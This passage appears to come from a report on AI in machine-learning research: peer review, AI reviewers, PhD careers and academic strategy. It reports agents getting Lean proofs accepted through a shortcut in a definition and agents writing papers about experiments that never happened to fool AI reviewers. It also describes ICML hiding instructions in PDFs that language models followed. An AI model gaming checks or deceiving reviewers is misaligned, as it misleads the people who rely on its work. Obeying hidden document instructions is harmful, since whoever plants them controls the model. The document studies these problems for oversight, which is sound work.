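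Emi also found that reviews with more AI involvement were longer and gave higher scores, and concluded that reviewers had delegated their judgement to AI as well as their writing. Another explanation is that reviewers who are lenient, or know little about the subject, are more likely to use AI.

In November 2025, ICLR warned that anyone who posted a very poor review, with false claims or invented references, could have their own papers rejected. The organisers then ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had classed as entirely AI-written. Area chairs took this into account when reporting low-quality reviews. ICLR said it would remove reviewers who were reported repeatedly from its pool, but it did not punish reviewers based on a detector alone.

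### ICML's hidden instructions

ICML 2026 used a trap that does not depend on writing style. The conference had two sets of rules for reviewers. The conservative rules in ICML's *LLM Policy* banned language models at every stage, apart from incidental use in tools such as spelling checkers. The permissive rules let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and polish the review. Reviewers stated a preference, and the organisers did not apply the ban to anyone who had strongly preferred the permissive rules.

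*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the trap worked. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, that told a language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in its answer would unknowingly submit the two phrases. The chance of drawing any particular pair is less than one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer would almost never use both by accident. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked every case.

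They found 795 such reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Of these people, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered, and ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with them. It also deleted the 795 reviews. It removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, far below Pangram's 21% for ICLR, but the two figures measure different things. ICML counted only reviews by people under the ban, then divided by all reviews, including those whose authors were free to use AI. The trap could also miss AI use, so the 1% is a minimum. Reviewers could avoid it by removing the hidden text or rewriting the answer, and word of the trap spread early in the review period. Some models also ignored the instruction, though most followed it more than 80% of the time.

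The penalty also affected ICML acceptance as a credential, because about 2% of submissions were rejected for something their authors had done as reviewers, regardless of the papers' quality. Some of these papers already had a full set of reviews. Area chairs also had to replace the deleted reviews late in the process, which probably made decisions on other people's papers slightly worse. The organisers accepted these effects because they thought letting people break the rule freely would damage trust more.

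### Trials that assigned AI at random

Conferences have also run controlled tests of AI in reviewing. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, gave reviewers automatic feedback. For each paper, they randomly chose whether none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system of five language models checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks, then sent the reviewer private suggestions. The system had no access to the reviewer's scores and added no criticisms of its own. Each review cost about 50 cents to process.

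Of the reviewers who got advice, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of those who did not. So the advice led about one reviewer in six to make a revision they otherwise would not have made. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. Reviews grew by an average of 80 words among people who revised after getting advice, but those people were probably more conscientious already. Comparing everyone chosen for advice with everyone not chosen is fairer, and gives a gain of 14 words. Clearer reviews help authors improve their papers, but they don't necessarily lead committees to better decisions.

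In a trial at ICML 2026, the organisers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to the conservative or the permissive rules. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), the choice of rules had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or final decisions. Reviews under the permissive rules were 5.5% to 7.7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly better.

The trial, however, measured the effect of the rules rather than of AI use itself. Some reviewers under the ban used AI anyway, as the hidden phrases showed, and some under the permissive rules presumably did not, which would shrink any difference between the groups. AI could also have changed many decisions and still had an average effect near zero, if it led reviewers to accept some papers they would have rejected and to reject as many that they would have accepted. Detecting this would require a version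 of the consistency experiment with two committees under each set of rules. The result does count against Emi's explanation of the high scores in AI-written reviews, because allowing AI should have raised scores if AI itself inflated them.

### An AI review for every paper

AAAI went further for its 2026 conference, giving each of the 22,977 papers in full review one AI-written review, labelled as such, alongside at least two human reviews. The AI review contained no score and did not replace any human reviewer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examined each paper in five steps, covering its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. The system could run code to test a calculation and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. It produced all the reviews within a day,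 at less than a dollar each.

Authors and reviewers then filled in 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap, 0.67 points, was for identifying technical errors, followed by 0.61 for raising points the respondent had not considered. Respondents rated AI reviews worse on the other three, finding them more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions.

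Among reviewers and area chairs, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. This last figure matters most for the value of acceptance, because an AI review that finds real errors but rarely changes anyone's mind improves the paper but does little to improve the selection of papers.

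The survey has weaknesses. Participation was voluntary, respondents knew which reviews came from AI, and the people who built the system also ran the survey. Authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers, and authors are poor judges of whether a criticism should have led to their paper's rejection. Biswas and colleagues also planted errors in published papers, and their system caught substantially more than a language model with a simple prompt. This is better evidence than the survey because they knew where the errors were, but planted errors may be easier to find than the errors authors actually make.

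### How closely AI reviewers match people

A conference that let AI decide which papers to accept would need it to choose roughly the papers that people choose. Yamada and colleagues built an automated reviewer to grade papers written by their system, the AI Scientist, and tested it on past ICLR submissions. They report a balanced accuracy of 66% for papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. The human committees in the 2021 experiment also scored 66% when judged against each other.

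Equal averages conceal very different reviewers. If the conference accepts 25 papers out of 100, the error rates that Yamada and colleagues give produce these results:

| Per 100 papers | Second human committee | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts papers that the conference accepted | 12 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| Accepts papers that the conference rejected | 13 of 75 | 39 of 75 |
| Total accepted | 25 | 60 |

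The human committee accepts the right number of papers, but its choices differ from the conference's. The AI reviewer finds most of the papers the conference accepted, but only because it accepts almost everything that looks respectable. With a stricter threshold, it would accept fewer papers overall but miss more of those the conference accepted. The model is old, and newer ones may do better, but leniency is a recurring fault in AI reviewers. For example, reviewers of the FARS papers gave them much lower average scores than an AI reviewing tool did.

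*AiraXiv* (2026) describes a publishing platform that gives authors AI reviews in about ten hours. At a conference that used it, the AI scores correlated with the human decisions at 0.43. A randomly chosen accepted paper would have a higher AI score than a randomly chosen rejected one 78% of the time.

Such figures do not directly measure how far AI falls short of good judgement, because the human decisions are themselves noisy and even a perfect judge of quality would not match them perfectly. An AI reviewer that copied them exactly would not be an improvement either, since it would reproduce the chance element in the committee's choices. To show that AI reviewers select better papers, researchers would need a standard other than past decisions, such as whether results hold up when somebody repeats the experiment.

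Adding AI reviewers to a committee also helps less than the formula for k reviewers suggests, because the formula assumes that reviewers make independent errors, while eight reviews from one model share its systematic errors. If thousands of reviewers consult the same two or three chatbots, their scores may agree more closely without becoming any better at identifying good work, and a consistency experiment would then wrongly show an improvement.

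### When automated writing meets automated reviewing

Some researchers fear a worse outcome, in which AI-written papers and AI-written reviews reinforce each other. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model this as a mathematical game in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*. Authors choose between research designed to win acceptance and exploratory research that may fail. Reviewers choose between careful checking and shortcuts, such as judging a paper by whether it looks complete. People can make any of these choices without AI, but with AI, acceptance-seeking papers and shortcut reviews take much less work.

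The worked example sets the benefit of an acceptance at 1. An acceptance-seeking paper costs 0.1 to produce and an exploratory one costs 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of the first kind and 65% of the second, while reviewers who take shortcuts do the reverse. If every reviewer is careful, acceptance-seeking work earns 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 and exploration earns 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45, so exploration pays better. If every reviewer takes shortcuts, the earnings are 0.55 and 0.25. When a share y of reviews are shortcuts, the advantage of acceptance-seeking work is

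−0.1 + 0.4y,

which becomes positive once a quarter of reviews are shortcuts. Reviewers have a similar tipping point. Acceptance-seeking papers add to the pile, a bigger pile makes careful checking more tiring, and in the example reviewers switch to shortcuts once more than half of authors seek acceptance.

The community can then settle into a state where authors explore and reviewers check papers, or one where authors chase acceptance and reviewers take shortcuts. In the second state, no one gains by behaving better alone. If an accepted paper written to win acceptance is worth 0.6 of an exploratory one, the second state yields 40% less scientific value. Publication counts would not show the loss, because both states produce 65 accepted papers for every 100 submitted.

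To leave the bad state in this example, a conference would have to arrange careful outside reviews for more than 75% of papers or pay reviewers enough to make checking worthwhile. Cheap tools could easily bring the bad state about. If they let acceptance-seeking authors submit two papers for every exploratory one, those authors earn 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, against 0.45 for exploratory authors, even when every reviewer is careful, so the good state is no longer stable.

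Liu and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data, so the model is not evidence that any conference has crossed a tipping point. Its conclusion also reverses if acceptance-seeking papers are more useful than exploratory ones, as they might be in a field that needs many small improvements. The model does show that the outcome depends on whether shortcut reviewing favours papers built to please reviewers, and whether a growing workload drives reviewers to take shortcuts.

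Laboratory tests of AI reviewers are discouraging. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment called BadScientist, in which agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place. AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them, and some raised concerns about integrity but still gave a passing score. Liu and colleagues also cite a test in which rewording a paper without changing its content changed its AI scores. *AiraXiv* reports that when authors revised their papers after reading an AI review, the revised versions generally got higher AI scores. The revisions may have improved the papers, or only made them better suited to the reviewer, as happened when Google's ScientistTwo revised its drafts for its built-in AI reviewer.

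Evidence from real conferences is more favourable. On *AiraXiv*, AI reviewers gave AI-written submissions lower scores than human-written ones, and Emi found that ICLR submissions with more AI text got worse reviews. At ICML, letting reviewers use AI barely changed decisions. These results come from ordinary authors, whereas the agents in BadScientist were trying to deceive. The model describes what happens as more authors learn to tailor their papers to the reviewer, which no conference has yet been able to observe.

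There is less evidence on the second point. ICLR's submissions had far outgrown its pool of reviewers by the time Pangram reported that 21% of the conference's reviews were fully AI-generated. The heavier workload is a natural explanation for why reviewers used AI, but chatbots also improved in the same period and would have tempted reviewers anyway.

AI could also weaken the cycle by making careful checking easier. The economist Alex Imas, whom Emi quotes, objects that finding out whether an AI review is any good takes as much work as reviewing the paper. That is true of an overall verdict, such as "the contribution is limited", but much less true of a specific claim. A person can check in minutes whether the third step of a proof fails or a reference does not exist. Few volunteers would have looked up every entry in a bibliography, but ICLR used AI-era software to search submissions for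 invented references and left the decision to people. Its chairs said that the search partly explains the conference's unusually high number of desk rejections, 779 in all.

How much AI reviewers can check also depends on what authors submit. Liu and colleagues cite an audit of automated research systems in which an AI auditor looked for hidden faults, such as leaked test data or a benchmark chosen after the results were known. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the manuscript, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the code and logs from the experiments. Most of the faults that make a small benchmark gain worthless are of this kind, and a reviewer who reads only the paper, human or AI, has little chance of seeing them.

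## What surveys, career data and first-hand accounts show about PhD students

PhD students write many of the papers that conferences now struggle to review. They spend their time reading, choosing questions, coding, running experiments, judging results and writing. Agents can now do most of the coding and run many of the experiments. In the latest data, new computing PhDs were still finding jobs easily, but those data cover people who graduated before agents could do this much. The effect on training is less certain, because students have learned to choose questions and judge results mainly by doing the tasks that agents are taking over.

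### Which parts of the work agents do

Researchers use AI most for reading. In 2025 the academic publisher Elsevier surveyed 3,200 researchers worldwide, and 58% said they used AI, up from 34% a year earlier. 61% used it to find recent research, 51% to summarise literature and 41% to prepare grant applications, according to *Elsevier reports*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology. These shares presumably refer only to AI users, since 61% is more than the 58% of respondents who used AI at all. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) is a think-aloud study, in which people describe what they are doing as they work. Its participants relied on AI tools most when they entered an unfamiliar field, and none handed over a whole project.

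Agents can search the literature as well as summarise papers. Gusev and Bernal Neira found that their agents searched more widely than they could themselves. They also cite an audit that found no invented references among the 1,814 in 49 papers by Google's ScientistTwo, which checks its references before it finishes a paper. But some FARS papers contained invented references, so a student still has to know which kind of tool produced a literature review.

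The clearest case of AI coding and running experiments in a working product is the search-suggestion campaign at Meta. In each round, a language model looked through the literature and the company's code for ideas, picked seven changes, and wrote the code for each. The system then trained the seven versions in parallel. A student on an incremental project does the same things one at a time. But the agents needed a good deal of preparation. In an earlier version, a third of their code edits were malformed, and that share fell to under 1% after engineers replaced the full record of past experiments with a short, structured one.

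Particle physicists describe a similar change in a field where a single analysis can take up most of a doctoral student's time. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a short physics prompt, a general description of how such analyses proceed, and archived data from particle colliders. The agent chose which collisions to study, estimated the background and the uncertainties, ran the statistics and drafted the paper. They report that an expert reading such a paper quickly usually can't tell it from a junior graduate student's work. One of the measurements was new for the collider that produced the data.

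A quick reading is a low standard, and Moreno and colleagues examined only two of the analyses closely. They present the others as demonstrations, not scientific results. They also cite a benchmark in which agents had to reproduce published searches for new particles. No agent reliably beat a physicist working with AI.

People have kept more of the work of choosing questions and judging results. At Meta, Li and colleagues say, the engineer's role changed from "hypothesis executor" to "research director". Engineers who used to form a hypothesis, implement it and check the result now set the objective, find out why the agents fail and decide what to deploy. Directing the agents takes close attention. In the earlier version, the agents tried eight times in a row to tune the training algorithm, without success, until an engineer pointed them towards the network's design. On another occasion,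 the agents kept a harmful change through 18 further experiments before noticing and reversing it. Li and colleagues conclude that the new role requires deeper expertise than the old one.

Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents chose their own problems within a topic, but nobody yet knows whether they chose well. The agents in the shadow evaluations were poor judges of their own results.

Checking agents' work takes time, which reduces what students gain by using them. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists that Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published in September 2026. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time on checking. The other 54% spent a quarter or less, so the survey shows that checking reduces the benefit but not that it cancels it.

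A new student may do worse than these scientists. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) says that the time needed to check a result depends on the researcher's expertise, how novel the result is and how much evidence exists. Suppose an agent does an analysis that would have taken an experienced researcher or a first-year student ten hours. If the researcher can check it in two hours and the student needs twelve, the agent saves the researcher eight hours but adds two to the student's work. The student may learn something in that time, but only from checking the analysis.

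Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that language models lower the barrier for researchers who are not native English speakers, and that complex language is becoming an unreliable sign of a paper's quality. A supervisor who receives a fluent draft can no longer assume that the student understood the argument well enough to write it.

### Enrolment and first jobs

The most detailed figures on doctoral students in computing come from CRA's annual Taulbee Survey, which covers departments that award doctorates in the United States and Canada. CRA collected the latest data in the autumn of 2025. As the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* explains, the figures on degrees refer to the academic year 2024–25 and those on new students to 2025–26. US departments reported on 2,093 new PhDs and knew what 1,515 of them did next, according to the Computing Research Association's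 *Doctoral Programs*:

| First job | New PhDs | Share of known outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 935 | 61.7% |
| Academia | 488 | 32.2% |
| Government | 44 | 2.9% |
| Other or self-employed | 37 | 2.4% |
| Unemployed | 11 | 0.7% |

The unemployment figure is much lower than that for computing graduates in general. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) puts unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates at about 7.1%, and notes that philosophy and art history graduates have higher employment rates. It attributes the problem partly to the large number of students who enrolled during the coding boom.

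The comparison depends on the 578 new PhDs whose employment status their departments didn't know. For unemployment among all 2,093 to match the 7.1% rate of other graduates, about 138 of the 578, or one in four, would have to be out of work. This is possible, because departments may find it easier to trace former students who have joined well-known companies.

These figures are weak evidence about the effect of AI agents because most of the people in the table began their doctorates around 2020 and looked for work by 2025. The figures also cover all of computing, and hiring varies from year to year. Among 63 departments that CRA has followed since 2020, industry's share of new PhDs fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. An effect of AI on hiring would have to be large to stand out from changes of this size.

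In 2025, a doctorate already led mainly to jobs outside universities. The median department awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each tenure-track professor. At that rate, a professor who supervises students for 30 years trains 13 or 14 PhDs, and only one of them can take over the professor's post. Most doctoral students therefore need skills that employers outside academia will pay for, and a list of conference papers helps them only if those employers value it.

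Fewer students are starting doctorates, even though more people are applying. Applications to the same 63 departments rose by 78% between 2022 and 2025, from 19,913 to 35,490, and international applications grew almost twice as fast as domestic ones. But the number of new computer science doctoral students fell by 15% in 2025, to 1,446. Visa and immigration problems are probably part of the explanation. About 64% of the new computer science doctoral students in 2025 came from outside the country, and CRA lists these problems among the probable causes of a decline in master's enrolment.

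Other fields have also cut back. Major research universities accepted 15% fewer doctoral applicants across all subjects for autumn 2026, the second substantial drop in a row, according to Miller and Smith's *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*, published by the Association of American Universities. If AI were making the machine-learning PhD in particular less attractive, applications to computing departments should have fallen first, but they rose. However, most people who entered in 2025 had applied the previous winter, before many of the developments that worry students now.

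The number of doctorates awarded is still rising because it reflects earlier admissions. The 63 departments awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, 16.1% more than in 2024. CRA expects the smaller intake to reduce the number of new PhDs in the early 2030s, so students who start now may face less competition from one another, regardless of how AI agents develop.

Students also need computing power, and universities have far less of it than companies. Bhalgat (2025), who spent four years as a doctoral student at Oxford, writes in *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?* that training a single large model for images and text costs more than most academic laboratories spend on research in a year. Work with agents can also require more computing power than a student has. The Meta campaign used 360,000 GPU-hours, which would take a student with eight GPUs more than five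 years of running day and night, about the length of a doctorate.

### The dispute over whether to start

Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative AI team, advised people in August 2025 not to start a PhD in AI. A doctorate takes five to seven years, and he expects researchers to have solved most of AI's problems by then, including its use in robots (Shibu, 2025, *A Ex-Google AI Pioneer Says Getting a Ph.D. in Artificial Intelligence*). He makes exceptions for young subfields such as AI for biology, and also for people who are "obsessed with the field" (quoted in Windows Central).

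Tarifi's prediction runs to between 2030 and 2032, so nobody can test it yet. He also runs a company that builds AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in the idea that they will soon do this work. More importantly, his argument treats a PhD as valuable only for the problem it solves, and his own career suggests otherwise. His 2012 doctorate was on a theory that combined neuroscience, geometry and machine learning. He then spent nearly a decade at Google and worked on generative AI. His training and degree could be useful to him even if his thesis topic did not stay important.

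Bhalgat's advice is narrower. Someone who wants to work on video generation or other problems that depend mainly on scale may learn more from three or four years as a research engineer at a company, because companies have the data and computers. A PhD makes sense for someone who needs the degree to become a professor, or who wants to work on a question that rewards long concentration and needs little computing power. Bhalgat agrees with Tarifi that a large model may solve a student's problem halfway through the doctorate, but thinks that skills such as turning a vague question into a tractable one carry over to the next topic. This is one person's view, formed in computer vision, where companies have a particularly strong advantage.

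The economist Isaiah Andrews of MIT deals with the uncertainty more formally. Andrews (2026), in *Some Thoughts on AI and Research*, a note written in April for doctoral students in economics, distinguishes three cases:

- AI models become better than people at every intellectual task.
- Models become excellent at what they now do passably, such as coding, writing and proofs, but stay below good human performance at other things, such as choosing problems.
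- Progress levels off a little above the present level, which Andrews considers implausible.

If models surpass people at everything, no skill a student learns now will be valuable, so Andrews sets that case aside when advising students on what to learn. In the other two cases, students should learn to use the tools well and to find mistakes in their output. If models stay weak at choosing problems, the ability to choose good ones becomes more valuable as the rest of research gets easier. Andrews suggests that students who develop statistical methods attend at least one applied lunch and one applied seminar every week from their third year, to find out what difficulties other researchers have now rather than those described in the published literature.

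Andrews also explains that ignoring the tools is risky because universities and journals set their standards by what other candidates produce. A student who does not use AI when the others do ends up worse off than if the tools had never existed. By the same reasoning, widespread use of AI will speed up the existing race to publish more papers.

The note assumes that its readers want to finish their PhDs. For somebody deciding whether to begin one, the case in which models surpass people at everything does matter, because a person who takes a job now earns money in every case. Let p be the probability of that case, V the extra lifetime income from a doctorate if it does not happen, and W the income a student gives up while studying. On money alone, the doctorate is worth starting if

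(1 − p) × V > W.

If V is $400,000 and W is $200,000, p must be below 50%. These amounts are invented, but the formula helps show where people disagree. Tarifi's forecast implies a p close to 100% for most AI research. His exception for obsessed people also fits, because someone who enjoys research for its own sake gets something from the PhD even if it never pays.

The machine-learning researcher Truyen Tran assumes that students will keep doing PhDs but asks for a higher standard. In the guide *PhD resources for the AI phase transition* (2026), Tran keeps the usual requirement that a thesis be novel and substantial, but would judge novelty against the strongest baseline AI can generate as well as against the literature. Tran says students should ask what remains once they and a team of AI agents have explored the obvious ideas.

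The test is practical for projects whose results can be scored. For a few thousand dollars, a laboratory could have a system like ScientistTwo try a problem before a student commits years to it. But the baseline keeps improving, so a student who passed at the start would need to repeat the test with newer agents before the defence. A student in a poor department might be able to afford only a weak baseline, and so pass too easily. On open questions, agents write bad papers for reasons that take an expert to explain. These questions may have no score to compare, so examiners would still have to rely on their judgement.

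Tran's test also measures only the thesis, not how much the student learned. A student might learn a lot from a project that an agent could have finished in a week, and very little from one in which agents produced a result that no other agent had found.

### When agents do the exercises

Incremental papers have been a large part of how students learn to do research. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how a junior researcher usually takes a small, well-defined part of someone else's project and learns the field by completing it. Agents now do those parts. The remaining work resembles that of a group leader, who chooses a direction, divides up the tasks and decides which results to trust. People used to reach that job after years of smaller tasks.

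Cost also discourages research groups from hiring beginners. Suppose a doctoral student costs a group $80,000 a year. At ScientistTwo's average of $3,765 per paper, the same sum buys about 21 papers, far more than a student writes in a year. A group leader who only wants papers would hire one experienced person and spend the rest on agents. But Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that experienced researchers all start as junior ones, so a field that stops training them will have none left a generation later. They want funders to pay for training as a shared long-term investment instead of leaving it to each group's budget.

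Some evidence suggests that employers outside universities share this preference for experience. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study with data up to September 2025, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to language models fell by about 16% in relative terms, while employment of people aged 35 to 49 in those occupations grew by more than 8%. Another study, of 62 million workers, found that firms adopting generative AI employed fewer junior staff, mainly because they hired more slowly. Neither study was a controlled experiment or looked at researchers, and the CRA figures show no such fall for new PhDs so far.

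Controlled experiments give some support to the worry about learning. In one that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, students with unrestricted access to a language model did better on their exercises than students without it, but worse once the model was taken away. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers also did better on the exercises, and afterwards did about as well on their own as students who had never had a model.

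Earlier experiments found that AI assistance helped the weakest performers most on short writing and consulting tasks. Those findings are compatible with this one, because the earlier experiments measured the quality of work done with AI, while this one also measured what people could do without it, which is the ability a doctorate is supposed to develop. But exercises with a known answer are much shorter and simpler than a research project, so the result may not carry over to PhD students, who spend years on one subject with a supervisor.

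How much a student loses also depends on what the routine work was teaching. Moreno and colleagues describe particle physicists writing thousands of lines of code that closely resemble code from dozens of earlier analyses, and argue that after a brief learning phase this adds almost nothing to a student's education. Gusev and Bernal Neira partly agree, and compare some research skills to arithmetic after the calculator, which people should understand but need not perfect. But they acknowledge that children still learn arithmetic by hand, and that practising a skill may be how people come to understand it.

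The hopeful reply is that students can start on harder questions sooner. Moreno and colleagues expect agents to free physicists for physical insight and new methods, and Andrews notes that AI lets students take on projects they otherwise could not. This is somewhat persuasive for students who already know their field, but less so for beginners. Incremental projects were good exercises for the same reason that agents are good at them, because a benchmark score shows within days whether an idea worked. An open question may give no clear answer for a year.

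Agents could in principle give students more practice instead of less. The Meta campaign ran about 35 experiments a day, or about a thousand a month. A student running one a day by hand would need three years to do as many. A student who wrote down beforehand which of the agents' changes ought to work, and why, could compare each prediction with the outcome, though thinking about each for ten minutes would take about six hours a day. A student who only read the final list of accepted changes would get almost none of this practice. It is unknown whether making such predictions would build the judgement that years of experiments used to build, and Gusev and Bernal Neira know of no tested way to reach an experienced researcher's level of understanding without those years.

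The board game Go offers a partial precedent. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the quality and novelty of human players' moves rose after programs overtook the best people, so people can learn from a stronger program. However, Go players have a reason to learn because they must choose their moves without help during a game. A doctoral student who has to publish to graduate has a reason to submit work done by an AI agent instead of learning to do it.

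Universities could remove that incentive by separating research exercises from publication. Mathematics students prove theorems as exercises that others proved long ago. A machine-learning student could similarly reproduce a method, try to improve it and explain the outcome to an examiner, without submitting anything to a conference. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend assessing understanding directly, since a finished result no longer implies it. This would take examiners more time per student than counting accepted papers.

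## What academic researchers can still do

Academics were looking for ways to stay useful before agents could do research. In *Choose Your Weapon*, Togelius and Yannakakis (2023) listed strategies for colleagues who felt they could no longer keep up with companies. Both professors had built their careers in a niche, AI for video games. They were worried about computing power. Ten years earlier, one or two people with ordinary workstations could write a ground-breaking paper. By 2023, one experiment that trained an agent to craft a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft had used 720 graphics processors for nine days and cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

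Some of their suggestions are less useful now. One was to give up on important work and keep publishing on small technical sub-questions, which they thought best suited people with secure jobs. Agents are now better at that kind of paper than at any other. Another was to fine-tune a large public model, which means training it a little further, for the researcher's own problem. Agents have done this too. The best system they found at Nokia Bell Labs was a fine-tuned public model.

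Togelius and Yannakakis also considered whether academics should try to scale anyway, but thought universities lacked both the money and the organisation for it. A large project takes many people months or years, but only one of them can be first author, and some do engineering that doesn't count as research. AI agents can now do much of that engineering, but universities still can't afford very large training runs.

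Their advice to try things that "shouldn't work" looks better now than in 2023. They pointed out that deep learning exists because some researchers kept working on neural networks when there were good theoretical reasons to stop. Agents give up early, as they did in the shadow evaluations, and Google's ScientistTwo drops any idea that fails a small first test. A person who pursues an idea despite discouraging early evidence is therefore doing something agents rarely do. But most such ideas fail, and a student who has to publish to graduate can't risk many failures.

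### Define problems and build evaluations

Building an evaluation means choosing an ability that matters, collecting tasks that require it and deciding what counts as a good answer. Yao recommends this work, and the shadow evaluations are a good recent example. They exposed agents' failures, such as abandoning ideas too soon, that a competition based on scores would have hidden. University researchers were well placed to run them because they know people with good unpublished papers who can grade an agent's attempt at the same question. The runs were fairly cheap, but the evaluations took a lot of expert time.

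Evaluations quickly become too easy, though. Gusev and Bernal Neira collected tests that researchers had repeated on newer models. When FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, came out in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a later expansion of the set. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published results. No agent scored above 21% on its hardest tasks in 2024, but a model released in late 2025 reached 78%, and its maintainers now consider the benchmark solved. A student who builds a benchmark in the first year of a doctorate may see models solve it before the defence.

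Agents can also build tasks, and they assembled the 1,000 in Scientist World without anyone reviewing the results. But they have not shown good judgement about what to measure. In Meta's search-suggestion campaign, engineers had to work out that the agents' first metric rewarded easy predictions, and then choose a better one. A student who can diagnose such problems has a skill that will stay useful after any one benchmark is obsolete.

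### Explain why methods work

A researcher can find out why an existing method works and when it will fail, instead of proposing a new one. In machine learning this includes interpretability, the study of what a trained network has learned and how it computes its answers. Togelius and Yannakakis recommended analysing public models, either by looking for the mechanisms inside them or by continuing to find new ways to break them.

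Optimisation offers a recent example of how valuable an explanation can be. Linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply a set of shops. The constraints enclose a many-sided solid called a polyhedron, and the simplex method walks along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. Practical software also uses tricks such as shifting the constraints very slightly. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts reports showing with colleagues that the simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial time, which means its running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

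In November 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that there is always a reasonably short path between any two corners of a polytope. The simplex method in its textbook form therefore cannot always be fast. Together with the earlier explanation of the method's speed, this result proves that shifting the constraints makes the method faster, so the earlier explanation is now more valuable.

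Explanations are less durable in machine learning, because a finding about one model's quirks may be obsolete when the next model comes out. Academics usually cannot look inside the strongest models, and Togelius and Yannakakis acknowledged that someone with more resources might benefit most. Agents can also do the routine part of explaining, as ScientistTwo does when it runs its own ablations.

Agents have done worse when nobody tells them which explanation to test. Both questions in the shadow evaluations were about how existing models behave, and the experts rejected the agents' papers. Explanations of techniques that many models share also last longer, since they stay useful as long as people use those techniques.

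### Replicate, audit and check

Agents now produce more than people can review, so checking their output looks like a secure job. Mathematics best shows what this work involves, because part of the checking there is automatic. The program Lean checks every step of a proof written as code, but people still have to make sure that the code proves the result stated in the paper.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but also allows the numbers to be zero, which makes it false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that false statement, so a definition that accidentally makes a theorem easy is more dangerous. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a group of agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut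 in a definition.

The Xena post applies this test to the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Checking can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic's AI formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code, and the Xena post reports that an attempt to compile it ran out of memory. Compiling it required a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

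Gusev and Bernal Neira doubt that people can make a career of checking AI agents' work. Their agents produced 45 potential papers and 8 experimental programmes in a few weeks, and reviewing them at three working days each would take about 160 working days. Agents also found all the known errors in that work. In one project, agents reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. Other agents later found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps, and the number fell to 203 in the final draft. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that rewarding people for the amount they check will encourage them to approve work they have not read.

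They propose auditing a random sample instead of reading everything. Suppose experts check n claims chosen at random and find no error. They can then be 95% confident that the error rate is below the value of p that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Academic researchers can estimate how often AI agents make errors by checking a random sample of their claims. If they check 60 claims and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. With 300 claims, the limit falls to about 1%. The sample size needed barely depends on how many claims the agents produced, so a small team can keep up with a very large output. However, this method may miss the particular error that will cause harm.

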